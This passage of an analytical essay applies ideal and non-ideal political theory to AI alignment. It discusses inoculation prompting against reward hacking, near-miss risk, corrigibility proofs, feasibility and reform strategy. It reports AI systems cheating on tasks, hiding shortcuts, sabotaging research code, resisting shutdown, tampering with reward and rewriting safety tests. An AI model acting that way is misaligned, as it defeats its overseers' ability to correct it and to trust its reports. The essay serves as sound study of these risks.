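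*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) summarizes the results of *inoculation*, in which the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior did not follow. The proposed explanation is that a model rewarded for forbidden cheating may learn to be the kind of system that defies people. If the instructions allow cheating, the model can learn to cheat without learning to defy anyone.

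In an ideal setup, training tasks would have no exploitable flaws and the instructions would forbid cheating. But developers cannot find every flaw, and the experiment suggests that when a task can be exploited, they may do better not to forbid cheating. This resembles the theory of second best more closely than the Google case does, because developers give up a condition of the ideal that they could easily have met.

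Inoculation has a drawback of its own. According to *Inoculation Adapters*, the 2026 paper *Conditional misalignment* found that the technique can hide misbehavior without removing it. A prompt resembling the one used in training then brings the misbehavior back, and even a prompt with the opposite meaning can do so. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measured the effect in a variant that uses a made-up word for the situation in which bad behavior is allowed. The table gives the model's misalignment scores under prompts that described its surroundings in different ways.

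| Prompt | Tests similar to training | Tests unlike training |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Mentions a sandbox | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Mentions a simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Mentions a quarantine | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Both scores more than double when the prompt mentions a quarantine, and a developer who tested only the default prompt would miss this increase. Users of a released model may also write such prompts innocently, since programmers often work in sandboxes.

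Two groups have tried to keep the benefit without the hidden triggers by confining unwanted learning to a removable part of the model. *Inoculation Adapters* uses an add-on that developers remove before release. Hu and colleagues confine what a model learns from detected cheating to a chosen set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this prevented cheating, including kinds the monitor could not detect, while the model still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors.

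### Near misses

In all these cases, a partial measure made things worse than they might have been. Some writers make the stronger claim that a nearly aligned AI could be worse than one nobody had tried to align. Brian Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, compares an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips with one whose values are almost human. The first has no direct reason to create minds, but the second may create a great many, and a small error could make their lives terrible. Tomasik calls this a *near miss*.

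In Tomasik's simplest example, an AI contains a perfect description of what humanity values, but a sign error makes it minimize those values instead of maximizing them. With this error, a more accurate description leads to a worse result. In a less artificial example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but it slightly misunderstands happiness and creates minds with severe mental illness.

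Near-miss risk would be about zero if nobody did any alignment research, because nobody would have aimed AI at human values. It would also be zero if the research succeeded perfectly. In between, the risk must rise to a peak and then fall, so whether more research increases it depends on which side of the peak we are on. This follows from the definition of a near miss, but we can't tell from the definition how high the peak is or where we are relative to it.

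Tomasik offers a rough calculation for people whose main aim is to reduce suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that cares about suffering can prevent at most that millionth, whereas a sign error could bring about all the rest. Giving an AI this concern would therefore increase expected suffering if the chance of a sign error were greater than one in a million. For someone who wants to create happiness, the same reasoning gives the opposite answer, since there would be little happiness to lose and much to gain.

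The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can estimate to within a factor of a million. A sign error would also have to survive every test, and Tomasik mentions some obvious protections, such as having independent teams write the same objective. The example with unhappy minds is harder to dismiss because it requires only a misunderstanding, and it has real precedents on a small scale. Some Buddhist organizations order birds in bulk to set them free, and hunters wait nearby to catch them again. This would not happen if people did not care about animals at all. Even so, Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals currently prevents more suffering than it causes.

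Tomasik is also unsure whether near misses are worse overall. An AI that only maximized paperclips might simulate suffering creatures whenever that was useful, while one with roughly human values might at least avoid the worst cruelty. Tomasik suggests studying how to avoid near misses, which people worried about them may find more effective than trying to increase or decrease alignment research as a whole.

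### Safety measures that postpone failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that partial safety might be worse than none even if an AI's values play no part in the problem. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would only fall from a greater height. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

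1. Sooner or later there will be a safety failure.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that we should not adopt the safety measures. They treat it as a puzzle and invite readers to decide which premise to give up, though they find the argument surprisingly hard to answer. They define a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people.

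Whether a safety measure is worth adopting can depend heavily on how certain a later failure is. Suppose a measure prevents an accident that would do one unit of harm, but lets AI advance to a stage where an accident would do ten. The measure is worth adopting if the chance of the later accident is below 10%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can stay ahead of danger for long, because fallible people must carry out every safety measure and near-perfect control gets harder as power grows, whereas a powerful system can do damage without any precision. Uncertainty about timing can also raise the expected harm. If harm grows with the square of time, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of harm, but an equal chance of failure in year 1 or year 9 does 41 on average. These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they rest largely on analogies and don't show that a failure on this scale is certain.

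The second premise also needs defending, because it ranks outcomes only by the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues give a counterexample themselves, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first successful attack will be fifteen times as deadly, but we should obviously still save it. The climber's case is different because a broken leg ends the climb. For the AI argument to work, an early disaster would have to stop or slow the development of more dangerous systems.

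Cappelen and colleagues reply that people might respond to a small disaster with precautions that prevent a larger one. That is possible, but it is a prediction about governments and companies, and the limited evidence does not favor it. Hu and colleagues note that cheating by AI models has already caused real-world incidents, and companies have since released more capable models. Those incidents were far smaller than the failures Cappelen and colleagues have in mind, so they are weak evidence about how people would react to 10,000 deaths.

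The argument does not apply to every safety measure either. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a measure could be a good idea if it works like handles fixed to the cliff, which help the climber get higher but also let her slow her fall. The argument is most plausible for measures that make a system seem safe enough to expand without limiting the damage it could do if it failed.

### Partial alignment and limited optimization

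Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that "partial alignment" is likely to be catastrophic. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that an imperfectly aligned AI could in principle still produce an excellent future. But an AI might act nicely 95% of the time, they argue, for many reasons that would not lead to a good outcome once it became very powerful. They add that researchers can study only systems weak enough to be safe, and that these will differ in critical ways from the first systems whose failure would be irreversible.

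Behavior that is 95% good need not produce 95% of a good future. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an objective that includes nearly every attribute people care about can still lead to disaster. But this happens because the robot pursues a fixed proxy to the limit, and the model does not show whether real systems will do that.

Marklund and colleagues examine that question in general terms. They consider a designer who gives an AI a fixed objective that scores outcomes. Their baseline is a system that acts without any information about its surroundings or about what people want, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor. It accomplishes nothing but does little damage. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between this baseline and what a very capable AI would produce by pursuing a random objective. They prove that a very capable AI will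 stay above the threshold only if

I ≥ D / p

where I is the number of bits of information that the objective contains about what people really want. D measures how far the threshold is above the result of pursuing a random objective, and p is the chance that a capable AI could bring about a particular outcome, taking the outcome for which this chance is highest.

Suppose values run from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.5, and pursuing a random objective scores about 0.01. Then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so this would take millions of comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is astronomically larger, because describing a single outcome could take terabytes and designers would need to describe millions or billions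 of alternatives in case the first was out of reach.

The basic theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, since trained models are useful largely because they generalize from one case to another. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups that share a value. They expect the requirement to remain enormous, because if one outcome is out of reach, similar ones usually are too. But if the groups were broad enough for an AI to reach a given group half the time, dividing by p would only double the requirement instead of multiplying it by a million. How pessimistic to be therefore depends on how well AI systems generalize about human values, which the theorem does not establish.

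The same paper has a more encouraging result, which Marklund and colleagues call "Goldilocks' Law". Under mild conditions, however little information designers can give, some combination of a proxy and a limit on optimization lets an AI do better than the baseline. The robot in the earlier table would have done nearly as well as possible if it had stopped at 6 and 4, even with a proxy that ignored half of what mattered. Developers already limit optimization by stopping training early or by keeping a model close to its earlier version. The theorem does not give the right limit, and a tighter limit also reduces what the system can achieve.

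Marklund and colleagues use the example of a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid to illustrate the danger of pursuing a proxy too far. If the proxy rewards fewer power cuts and more passed safety tests, a very capable agent might loosen the settings that trigger protective shutdowns and rewrite the simulator that tests them. An agent that did nothing, or acted at random, would be much safer. Designers could easily correct this proxy once they had thought of the problem, but they could not list every such problem in advance.

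### Systems that help to correct themselves

Paul Christiano took a more hopeful view of partial alignment in 2017, arguing that an approximately *corrigible* AI will tend to become more corrigible. An AI is corrigible if it helps people find and fix its mistakes, or at least lets them. If it wants to help its overseers and knows that its values may be slightly wrong, it has a reason to tell them about the flaws it notices and to help design a better successor. Designers would then only need to make the AI corrigible enough to start this process. Christiano compared the set of good starting points to a broad basin, where a ball released anywhere rolls toward the bottom.

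A toy model shows what this claim requires. Let d be the amount of fault in a system, from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst). Suppose the system hides a share d of its faults and helps people fix the rest, so that d × d remains. Retraining then adds new fault g, so the next version has d² + g. If g is 0.21, a system that starts at 0.5 improves to 0.46, then 0.42, and settles at 0.3. One that starts at 0.8 worsens to 0.85, then 0.93. The edge of the basin is at 0.7. If g is more than 0.25, there is no basin, and every system deteriorates.

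In this model, alignment doesn't have to be nearly perfect at the beginning, and it never becomes perfect. This would avoid Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, because a corrigible system would report that b was running out and people would change the proxy. But the model assumes that a slightly faulty system hides only a few of its faults. That assumption can fail, because a small fault in the disposition to accept correction can matter more than many faults elsewhere. The only fault in Carey's machine is one wrong sign, yet it avoids the shutdown button whenever it can.

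Experiments give some idea of how faults behave, though none has followed a system through many rounds of correcting itself. The model that sabotaged the code of the study about it began with a narrower fault, cheating on programming tasks, and then moved away from correction. When researchers told the model that cheating was allowed, the same fault did not spread. In Google's training run, penalizing talk of cheating made the model less likely to reveal its shortcuts, which in the toy model means people can fix fewer of them. So the width of the basin seems to depend partly on how developers train a system, and some attempts to make a model look more like the ideal may narrow the basin.

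## What counts as a feasible alternative

Comparing imperfect options helps a developer only if someone can carry them out. When a company calls a slower schedule infeasible and a critic answers that it could simply stop, they may agree on the facts but mean different things by "feasible". The company may mean that stopping would ruin it, while the critic may mean that nothing physically prevents it from stopping. The requirements an alignment theory can reasonably place on developers depend on which meaning is relevant.

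### Feasible for whom, by what means and by when

*Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) starts from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could bring it about. It makes this precise by specifying who acts, what they do, what outcome the action should produce, and in what circumstances. For example, the head of an AI company can order a one-year pause in training larger models at her own company next week, but she can't order other companies to pause. Several governments might achieve a wider pause by treaty in five years, though not by next week. Whether a pause is feasible therefore depends on who acts, by what means, and by what date.

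*Hard constraints*, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule an option out. Shannon's machine that searches every chess game to the end violates one. *Soft constraints*, such as economic conditions, institutions and habits, only make success less likely. Among options that violate no hard constraint, one is more feasible than another if an agent who tried it would be more likely to succeed.

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's measure of feasibility assumes that the agent tries, which makes a large difference. Suppose a company that tried to delay a release by six months would succeed 90% of the time, but there is only a 5% chance that its directors will try. The delay is highly feasible by this measure, yet the chance that it will happen this way is 4.5%. Wiens objects in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* that many ordinary judgments of feasibility are about the obstacles that stop people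 from trying. The 90% figure is useful to the directors, who are deciding whether to try, while a regulator who has to plan for what the directors are likely to do needs the 4.5% figure.

Agents can also loosen soft constraints over time, so an option out of reach now may be feasible later. Nobody can yet verify a language model's values by inspecting its parameters, but a developer can fund research that might make this possible. The present limit is an excuse for not verifying the model's values today, but not for failing to fund the research.

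### "Cannot" and "will not"

The philosopher David Estlund argues that people often call something infeasible when they mean only that nobody will do it. In his example, a man who dumps his rubbish by the roadside says he can't bring himself to stop. His selfishness explains his behaviour, but he still has a duty to stop. Estlund concludes that a theory of justice can be correct even if people will never live up to it.

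Wiens replies with Estlund's own account of ability, on which a person can do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. On that account, someone who makes a sincere and lasting effort to care more about strangers, and fails, is unable to care more, so at least some limits of motivation do restrict what justice can demand. Directors could similarly claim that they were unable to slow a schedule if they voted to slow it and lost their jobs to people who reversed the decision, but not if they never held the vote.

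Estlund argues that a person's own unwillingness does not excuse her. David Enoch replies that other people's unwillingness is still part of her circumstances. For one developer, a rival's refusal to slow down is a constraint much like a shortage of chips, and advice to that developer has to take it into account even though the rival is at fault. The same refusal can therefore limit what a theory requires of the first developer without limiting what it requires of the rival, or of the two together.

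Estlund discusses a case in which this reasoning seems to excuse everyone. A patient will die unless one surgeon cuts and another stitches, and a cut without stitches would only add to the pain. Both surgeons have gone golfing, and neither would do his part even if the other did. Each can truthfully say that going to the hospital alone would do no good. Two developers in a race can likewise each say that slowing down alone would achieve little, but this is a poor defence if each would keep racing whatever the other did. A developer who would slow down if its rivals did has a better defence, and can support it by offering terms that the rivals could verify.

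### How many values agents can agree on

Other limits do not depend on what anyone is willing to do. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, looks for one by modeling alignment as a conversation in which N agents, some human and some AI, discuss M objectives. Each objective assigns every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is actual, then exchange messages and update those beliefs. They agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two agents' expected scores are very likely to be within ε of each other.

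These agents are ideal. They are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and receive every message intact, and nobody tries to sabotage the conversation. Even so, Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of communication needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. The logarithm reflects the cost of precision, since it takes about 7 bits to specify a number between 0 and 1 to within 0.01. With 5 objectives, 10 agents and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 3,300 bits, leaving aside a constant factor. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the cost, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

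Nayebi proves higher bounds for conversations that follow certain patterns. In the table, ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are, and D is the number of possible states.

| Conversations covered | Bits needed in the worst case, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| All | M N² log(1/ε) |
| Those that leave beliefs no further apart than they began | M N² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Those that first build a shared starting belief in a standard way, with each bit shifting the evidence only modestly | M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

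D can be enormous. A hundred yes-or-no facts about a situation allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible states. If ν is 0.1, the last bound is then about 10²⁹ bits even for one objective and two agents, far more than all the world's computers can store. The task is still possible in principle, because Nayebi also gives a procedure by which the agents eventually agree.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable" and that developers should seek consensus on a small set. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), a talk that shares its title with an earlier version of the work, states the general principle that people should avoid in practice whatever is inefficient for ideal agents. This is the relaxation argument in its valid direction. If agents with unlimited computing power cannot solve a problem efficiently, real agents can't either. People can therefore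 learn from idealized theory what to stop attempting without building or approximating the ideal agents.

But the theorem assumes the best possible agents and a worst-case problem. It shows that agents need many bits to agree on some sets of objectives and beliefs, not that human values are among those sets. If some human values can be predicted from others, as when someone's view of cruelty to dogs is a good guide to their view of cruelty to cats, agents may need far fewer bits than the formula gives.

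The general bound is large only if M, the number of objectives, is large. A hundred thousand unrelated objectives and ten agents would need about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes, and developers already train language models on trillions of words. Careful human judgments about rare cases are harder to get than text, though. The number of bits becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives grows as fast as the number of possible states, which Nayebi says is possible. So the theorem is certain, but whether it places a hard constraint on developers or just adds to their work depends on how many independent things people value.

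Nayebi also warns about agents with limited computing power, which learn by sampling. When there are too many states to cover, these agents will miss rare ones in which the reward is badly wrong, so some reward hacking is inevitable. For a state that comes up once in a million trials, 100,000 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. Nayebi recommends concentrating on the most dangerous situations instead of covering all of them equally. ARC's attempt to estimate rare failures from a network's structure is another possible response, which a result about sampling does not rule out.

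### A guarantee for deference

If developers can agree on only a few values, they have to choose which ones. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes corrigibility, using five criteria from Soares and colleagues (2015). A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, does not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, does not try to get the button pressed, creates only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise does its job.

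Nayebi first proves that an agent maximizing a single reward cannot meet all five criteria in every environment with three features: shutdown gives no reward, some states that people regard as catastrophic give a positive reward, and the agent can tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the best genuine reward. Suppose the best genuine reward is 1, tampering raises it to 3, and each step counts 90% as much as the one before. An agent that never tampers can earn at most 10 in total, while one that tampers at the first step earns 27 from the second step onward.

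The proposed remedy gives the agent five separate scores, for deference, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, low impact and usefulness, weighted so that lower-priority scores can't outweigh higher-priority ones. Weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions if usefulness runs from −1 to 1 and any irreversible step lowers the impact score by at least half a point. An assistant scores +1 for deference if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts without asking, so waiting earns 20 more points after weighting. Acting could gain at most 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for impact and 2 for usefulness, a total of 19, so the assistant waits.

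In the off-switch game, the robot waits because the human's choice is informative, and it stops waiting for someone who errs too often. Nayebi's assistant, by contrast, is rewarded for waiting itself, so it waits for anyone, and people have to catch its mistakes. Nayebi shows that a corrigible assistant can do more harm than good, but that this design does good on balance if switching the assistant off is safe and the human reliably does so whenever the assistant's proposal looks worse than shutdown.

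Nayebi attributes the improvement to keeping the scores separate, but their weighted sum is still a single number. The assistant defers because deference carries the most weight and the scores are correct. An assistant that could tamper with the sum would have the same incentive to do so as before.

Developers would also have to learn the scores from data. Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation in a single decision is at most a constant times the error. With the weights above, the constant is 3.2. If the learned total has an error of 0.01 and imperfect planning loses another 0.01, the bound is 16%, even though 0.01 is only about one five-thousandth of the total's range. The theorem also requires the error to be small in every possible history, not just on average. Nayebi's result about sampling implies that learned scores are likely to fail this requirement in rare situations. Nayebi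 acknowledges that the remaining problem is data coverage and generalization.

The extension to many steps has a more restrictive condition. The safety margin for low impact must exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight an agent gives to a reward one step ahead, and S is the sum of the weights, with the weight on usefulness multiplied by its maximum value. The margin is smaller than the weight on low impact, and S is more than four times that weight, because three larger weights rank above it. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, and γ must be less than 1/9. Such an agent values a reward two steps away at most at about 1% of an immediate one. Larger weights do not help, because S grows too. The safety scores mostly test one step at a time, so a different proof might avoid this condition, but the existing theorem does not cover agents that plan far ahead.

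Checking is also limited, since Nayebi shows that no program can determine for every agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some other program finishes running, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs finish. Checking an agent over a fixed number of steps is feasible, so Nayebi recommends repeated audits over short periods. Developers could also build a system simple enough to verify, as Carey proposed for the shutdown module, though Nayebi doubts that people will restrict themselves to such systems.

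These results and an earlier theorem narrow the options. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, an objective that leaves out anything people value leads to disaster if a machine pursues it without limit. Nayebi argues that including everything may require too many resources. If both are right, developers should limit how hard a system optimizes or give priority to something other than a list of values, such as deference. In a later version of the corrigibility work, Nayebi (2026) calls such deference a "universally neutral" safety target. It is fairly neutral about a system's purpose but not about who controls the system, and people may find that as hard to agree on as any other value.

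### Competition, cost and deadlines

Most limits on developers are soft. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues name competition, lack of time and immature science among the constraints that separate Anthropic from a wiser civilization, which would also pay closer attention to the moral status of AI systems. They add that Anthropic still takes full responsibility for its actions.

These constraints depend on different people. Immature science limits every developer for now, because nobody can apply science that does not exist yet. Competition limits Anthropic in Enoch's sense, because Anthropic does not control what other companies do. But Anthropic's own releases are part of the competition its rivals face, and it sets many of its own deadlines.

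Anthropic could also stop developing frontier models, so its bet on developing them is a choice between two feasible options. The right choice depends on whether its safety work and influence reduce the danger from AI by more than its frontier development adds to it.

The statement about responsibility matters because it keeps people from using a soft constraint as an excuse. If a company says it could not test a model for longer, when it means that it would have lost its lead, other people cannot judge whether the lead was worth the risk.

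### The ideal as a gauge of permissible conduct

An ideal might still help settle what a developer may do while others fall short of it. Rawls thought that people in a nearly just society should resist injustice only by nonviolent means, but that militant resistance might be justified in a much less just one. Someone might similarly argue that developers may take risks now that would be wrong in a wiser civilization.

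We can test this by changing only the ideal. Suppose a developer believes that a wise civilization would test each new model for one year, then decides it would test for five. The world is now further from the developer's ideal, but that doesn't obviously affect whether the developer may release a model after three months, unless the change of mind came from new information about the risks. Discovering that the model can help people make biological weapons would obviously matter. What is permissible seems to depend on the actual dangers and alternatives, not on the distance to the ideal. This also explains Rawls's case. A nearly just society has elections and free speech, so peaceful protest can work and violence is unnecessary.

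Some philosophers hold that people should pursue an ideal only by means that resemble it, as when a movement for democracy runs itself democratically. A developer whose ideal is honest relations between people and AI might then refuse to test a model in fake scenarios, even if no other test could reveal a dangerous flaw. Defenders usually allow exceptions and require only that the means respect the values behind the ideal. The developer then has to weigh honesty against safety, and can do that without referring to the ideal.

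The ideal is not much help in assigning blame either, because even the most careful developers fall short of what a wiser civilization would do. If a company hides a failed safety test, it should be blamed mainly for deceiving people, which violates a far lower standard than the ideal.

An ideal may matter more where people haven't agreed on a minimum standard. People disagree about whether anyone can wrong an AI system at all, and they have no settled minimum for treating one decently. To judge whether training Claude under commercial pressure wrongs it, they may have to ask what fully satisfactory treatment would look like. They would also need facts about Claude that nobody has yet.

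### Professor Procrastinate

Sometimes the agent who will not do their part is the one making the decision. In 1986, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, which he is able to do. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is worse than declining and letting someone else write it.

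Suppose a developer is considering whether to train a more capable model and then use it only for safety research for a year before releasing it. The complete plan is worth 100. If the developer trains the model but releases it at once under commercial pressure, the result is worth −50. Declining the plan is worth 0. If p is the chance that the developer will finish what it starts, starting is worth

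100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

Starting has positive value only if p is greater than one third. It is worth −20 at p = 0.2 and 25 at p = 0.5.

*Possibilists* think the developer ought to start the plan regardless of p, the probability that it will finish, because it can finish and finishing is best. *Actualists* think it ought to start only if starting would turn out better than declining, given what it would actually do afterward. Since the developer cannot be sure what it will do, an actualist advising it now will base the advice on p.

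Following possibilism is dangerous for a developer whose p is 0.2. Actualism seems to release a developer from a demanding plan because the developer is unreliable. Jackson and Pargetter hold that the professor ought to accept and write, and also that he ought not to accept. This combination fits Estlund's distinction, though it sounds odd. Declining is the right choice given the developer's weakness, but the developer is still at fault for that weakness.

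For a regulator deciding whether to permit the training run, p is a forecast of what the developer will do, so the developer's assurance that it *can* wait a year is not enough. The developer, however, has some control over p. Suppose that giving an outside body control over the release would reduce the payoff by 10 and raise p from 0.2 to 0.7. Starting would then be worth 150 × 0.7 − 50 − 10 = 45. If that arrangement is feasible, starting with it in place is better for the developer than declining or starting without it.

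A description of the completed plan gives only its value, 100. The decision also depends on p and on the value of stopping halfway. If a half-finished plan were worth 20 instead of −50, the developer should start even if it were unlikely to finish.

### The charge of ideology

The people who decide what counts as feasible may have an interest in the answer. Walters, in *Non-ideal Theory as Ideology*, uses "ideology" for ideas and practices that both distort people's understanding and help some people dominate others. Ideology in this sense does not require prejudice. In Walters's example, a committee wins praise for its new subway, which has no elevators because the members pictured passengers like themselves.

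Mills argued that ideal theory, by assuming oppression away, let philosophers put off discussing it indefinitely, which suited a profession made up largely of well-off white men. He pointed out that a five-volume collection of 88 essays on Rawls included only one about race. That is good evidence that philosophers neglected race, but weaker evidence that idealization was the cause. Stahl argues in *What (if anything) is ideological about ideal theory?* that Mills and the philosopher Raymond Geuss have not shown that ideal theories necessarily distort people's understanding, or explained how they would keep an unjust society in place.

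Walters makes the opposite objection to non-ideal theory. Theorists who insist on realistic, step-by-step proposals exclude radical ones by their choice of method, without having to argue against them. Walters discusses Elizabeth Anderson, whose remedies for employers' power over workers include better protection for workers who quit and a say in how firms are run, all within a liberal market economy. Someone who thinks capitalism causes the problem will object that Anderson's method treats the cause as fixed. Walters largely agrees with Anderson's remedies but thinks a choice of method should not rule out more radical ones in advance.

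Both charges apply to alignment. A theorist who defines alignment by what idealized people would want can put off asking which actual people decide and who bears the risks. A developer who plans around a race can overlook the option of ending it, which MIRI now hopes an international agreement will do. Askell and colleagues partly avoid the second charge, because they use the idea of a wiser civilization to remind readers that the race results from choices. An ideal can be useful in this way even if it cannot rank a company's options. But a company could also call the race regrettable and do nothing to slow it.

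A theory can serve someone's interests and still be true, so neither charge refutes the theory it targets. But the charges do suggest checking claims about feasibility by asking, for each thing a theory treats as fixed, who could change it and whether the theorist or the theorist's employer would lose by the change. A company's claim that a slower schedule is infeasible should get more scrutiny on this point than a claim that it cannot yet read a model's values from its parameters, because the company would gain from being able to read them.

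Finally, Walters makes the same charge against the debate between ideal and non-ideal theory, arguing that it leads philosophers to think questions of method are the most urgent. Walters recommends dropping the debate and moving between the two approaches as problems require, but gives no rule for when to use which. This is reasonable advice for a philosopher choosing what to write about, but a developer choosing between training runs still needs to know which options are available and how likely it is to finish a run it starts.

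## Aiming at a perfect end state or fixing present failures

A developer who knows which options are feasible still has to decide what to work toward. They could describe a perfect outcome and choose steps that bring it nearer, or they could find out what is going wrong now and fix it. The redundancy objection does not settle this choice, because it concerns whether people need an ideal to tell which of two systems is better. A developer could rank every pair of options correctly without an ideal, make an improvement at every step, and still get stuck short of the best outcome, at a point where no single step is an improvement.

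### The highest mountain

Rawls used the ideal as a long-term goal for gradual reform, and the philosopher A. John Simmons defended this use with Sen's mountain analogy, in which height represents justice. Sen is right that we can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing about Everest. But someone who wants to reach the highest peak has to know where it is, because the nearest upward slope may lead to the top of a foothill, where every path goes down. Simmons thinks it matters less which of two lower peaks is higher than which one is on the way to the highest.

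Barrett criticises ideal theory but thinks this argument has force, and he describes two mechanisms behind it. In what he calls *combinatorial complexity*, two reforms are each good alone but bad together. Some people believe, for instance, that generous welfare programmes and open borders would each make a country more just, but that the programmes could not be sustained with the resulting immigration. Second-best problems arise from the same kind of interaction. In *transitional complexity*, two reforms are good together, but making one first blocks the other. A country might do best with both policies, yet if it opened its borders first, voters might stop supporting welfare.

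An invented example shows both mechanisms in AI. A company uses a model to write and run code, and a person approves each action. The company can make three changes: let the model work unattended, add an independent monitor of its actions, and give it access to the whole company network. The last column gives the overall value of each combination of changes.

| Works unattended | Independent monitor | Whole network | Value |
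|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 2 |
| Yes | No | No | 4 |
| No | Yes | No | 1 |
| No | No | Yes | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 |

Suppose the company starts with none of the changes and always makes the one that helps most. It first lets the model work unattended, which raises the value from 2 to 4. After that, neither remaining change helps on its own. Adding a monitor would lower the value while the model has so little access, and network access without a monitor would be dangerous. But all three changes together are worth 10. If the company had started with network access, the value would have risen only to 3 at first, but later steps could have raised it to 6 and then 10.

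Combinatorial complexity explains why the company gets stuck. Letting the model work unattended and giving it wide access are each an improvement alone, but together they have a value of only 1. The company can still escape by adding the monitor, accepting a value of 3 for a while, and then widening access. Transitional complexity could prevent this, because if the company dismisses the people who used to approve the model's actions, it may have nobody left who understands the work well enough to build the monitor.

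### Needing a map and having one

The table's eight rows are all filled in, but real reformers have tried very few of the possible combinations. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus argued that this puts ideal theorists in a dilemma. On smooth terrain, every improvement leads toward the top, so climbers don't need to know where the top is. The more irregular the terrain, the more they need to know and the less they can find out, because they can infer little about distant arrangements from nearby ones.

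Suppose a society has 30 yes-or-no features. If each contributes independently, 31 trials, one of the starting point and one of each change, are enough to find the best combination. If the effect of every feature depends on all the others, the only sure way to find the best is to try all 2³⁰ combinations, over a billion. If the combinations' values are completely random, each has a one in 31 chance of being better than the 30 that differ from it by a single feature. About 35 million combinations are therefore local peaks, where a search that changes one feature at a time can get stuck.

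Gaus concludes that an ideal can guide reform only on terrain between these extremes. Even there, reformers often have to choose between a nearby improvement they are fairly sure of and a distant ideal they know much less about.

Barrett adds that a target has to be more specific than a benchmark. Three people who accept Rawls's principles might disagree about whether a free market, a welfare state or socialism would best realize them, and therefore about whether nationalizing healthcare brings the ideal nearer. A target also has to be feasible, so its supporters must predict which institutions people could reach and by what route. Philip Tetlock's research suggests this is very hard, since even the best forecasters do little better than chance on social questions much more than five to ten years ahead.

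The ideal may also change. People's views of justice shift with experience, and new technology changes which institutions would best serve a given principle. A generation that gives up present improvements for a distant goal may learn that it was the wrong goal. Defenders of ideal theory reply that the ideal can be provisional, a best guess that people revise. That is a reasonable attitude to any theory, but it weakens the case for giving up present improvements, because a less certain goal justifies smaller sacrifices.

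AI developers can test far more alternatives than governments can, because they can train many versions of a model and compare them. This does not help with decisions they cannot reverse, such as publishing a model's parameters.

### Starting from problems

Anderson, Sen, Wiens and the philosopher David Schmidtz recommend starting from present problems instead. In Anderson's version, reformers begin with people's complaints, look for the causes, and test each remedy. Wiens suggests studying how institutions fail and designing new ones to avoid those failures. Schmidtz objects that theorists who assume full compliance leave out the problems that justice is supposed to solve. Pattison sees the routine patching of chatbots as the same method applied to AI.

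The mountain argument is weaker against these writers than it first appears, because someone solving problems need not always take the best single step. An engineer at the stuck company might notice that the model is slow because it has no network access, work out that wider access would be safe with a monitor, and propose both changes together. She would get from 4 to 10 by looking two steps ahead, without knowing that 10 is the best possible value.

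Caring about the long run takes more than looking a few steps ahead, and Barrett thinks problem-solvers have often neglected it. He would instead choose reforms that make a society better at improving itself, whatever it later decides to aim for. People learn more from some policies than from others. Some policies expire unless legislators renew them, while others create powerful groups with an interest in keeping them. The company could apply this idea by keeping a few reviewers after it lets the model work unattended, in case it wants a monitor later. Barrett warns that knowledge and flexibility can also serve bad ends, so he puts more weight on institutions that tend to preserve what works and expose what does not.

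### Three targets for alignment

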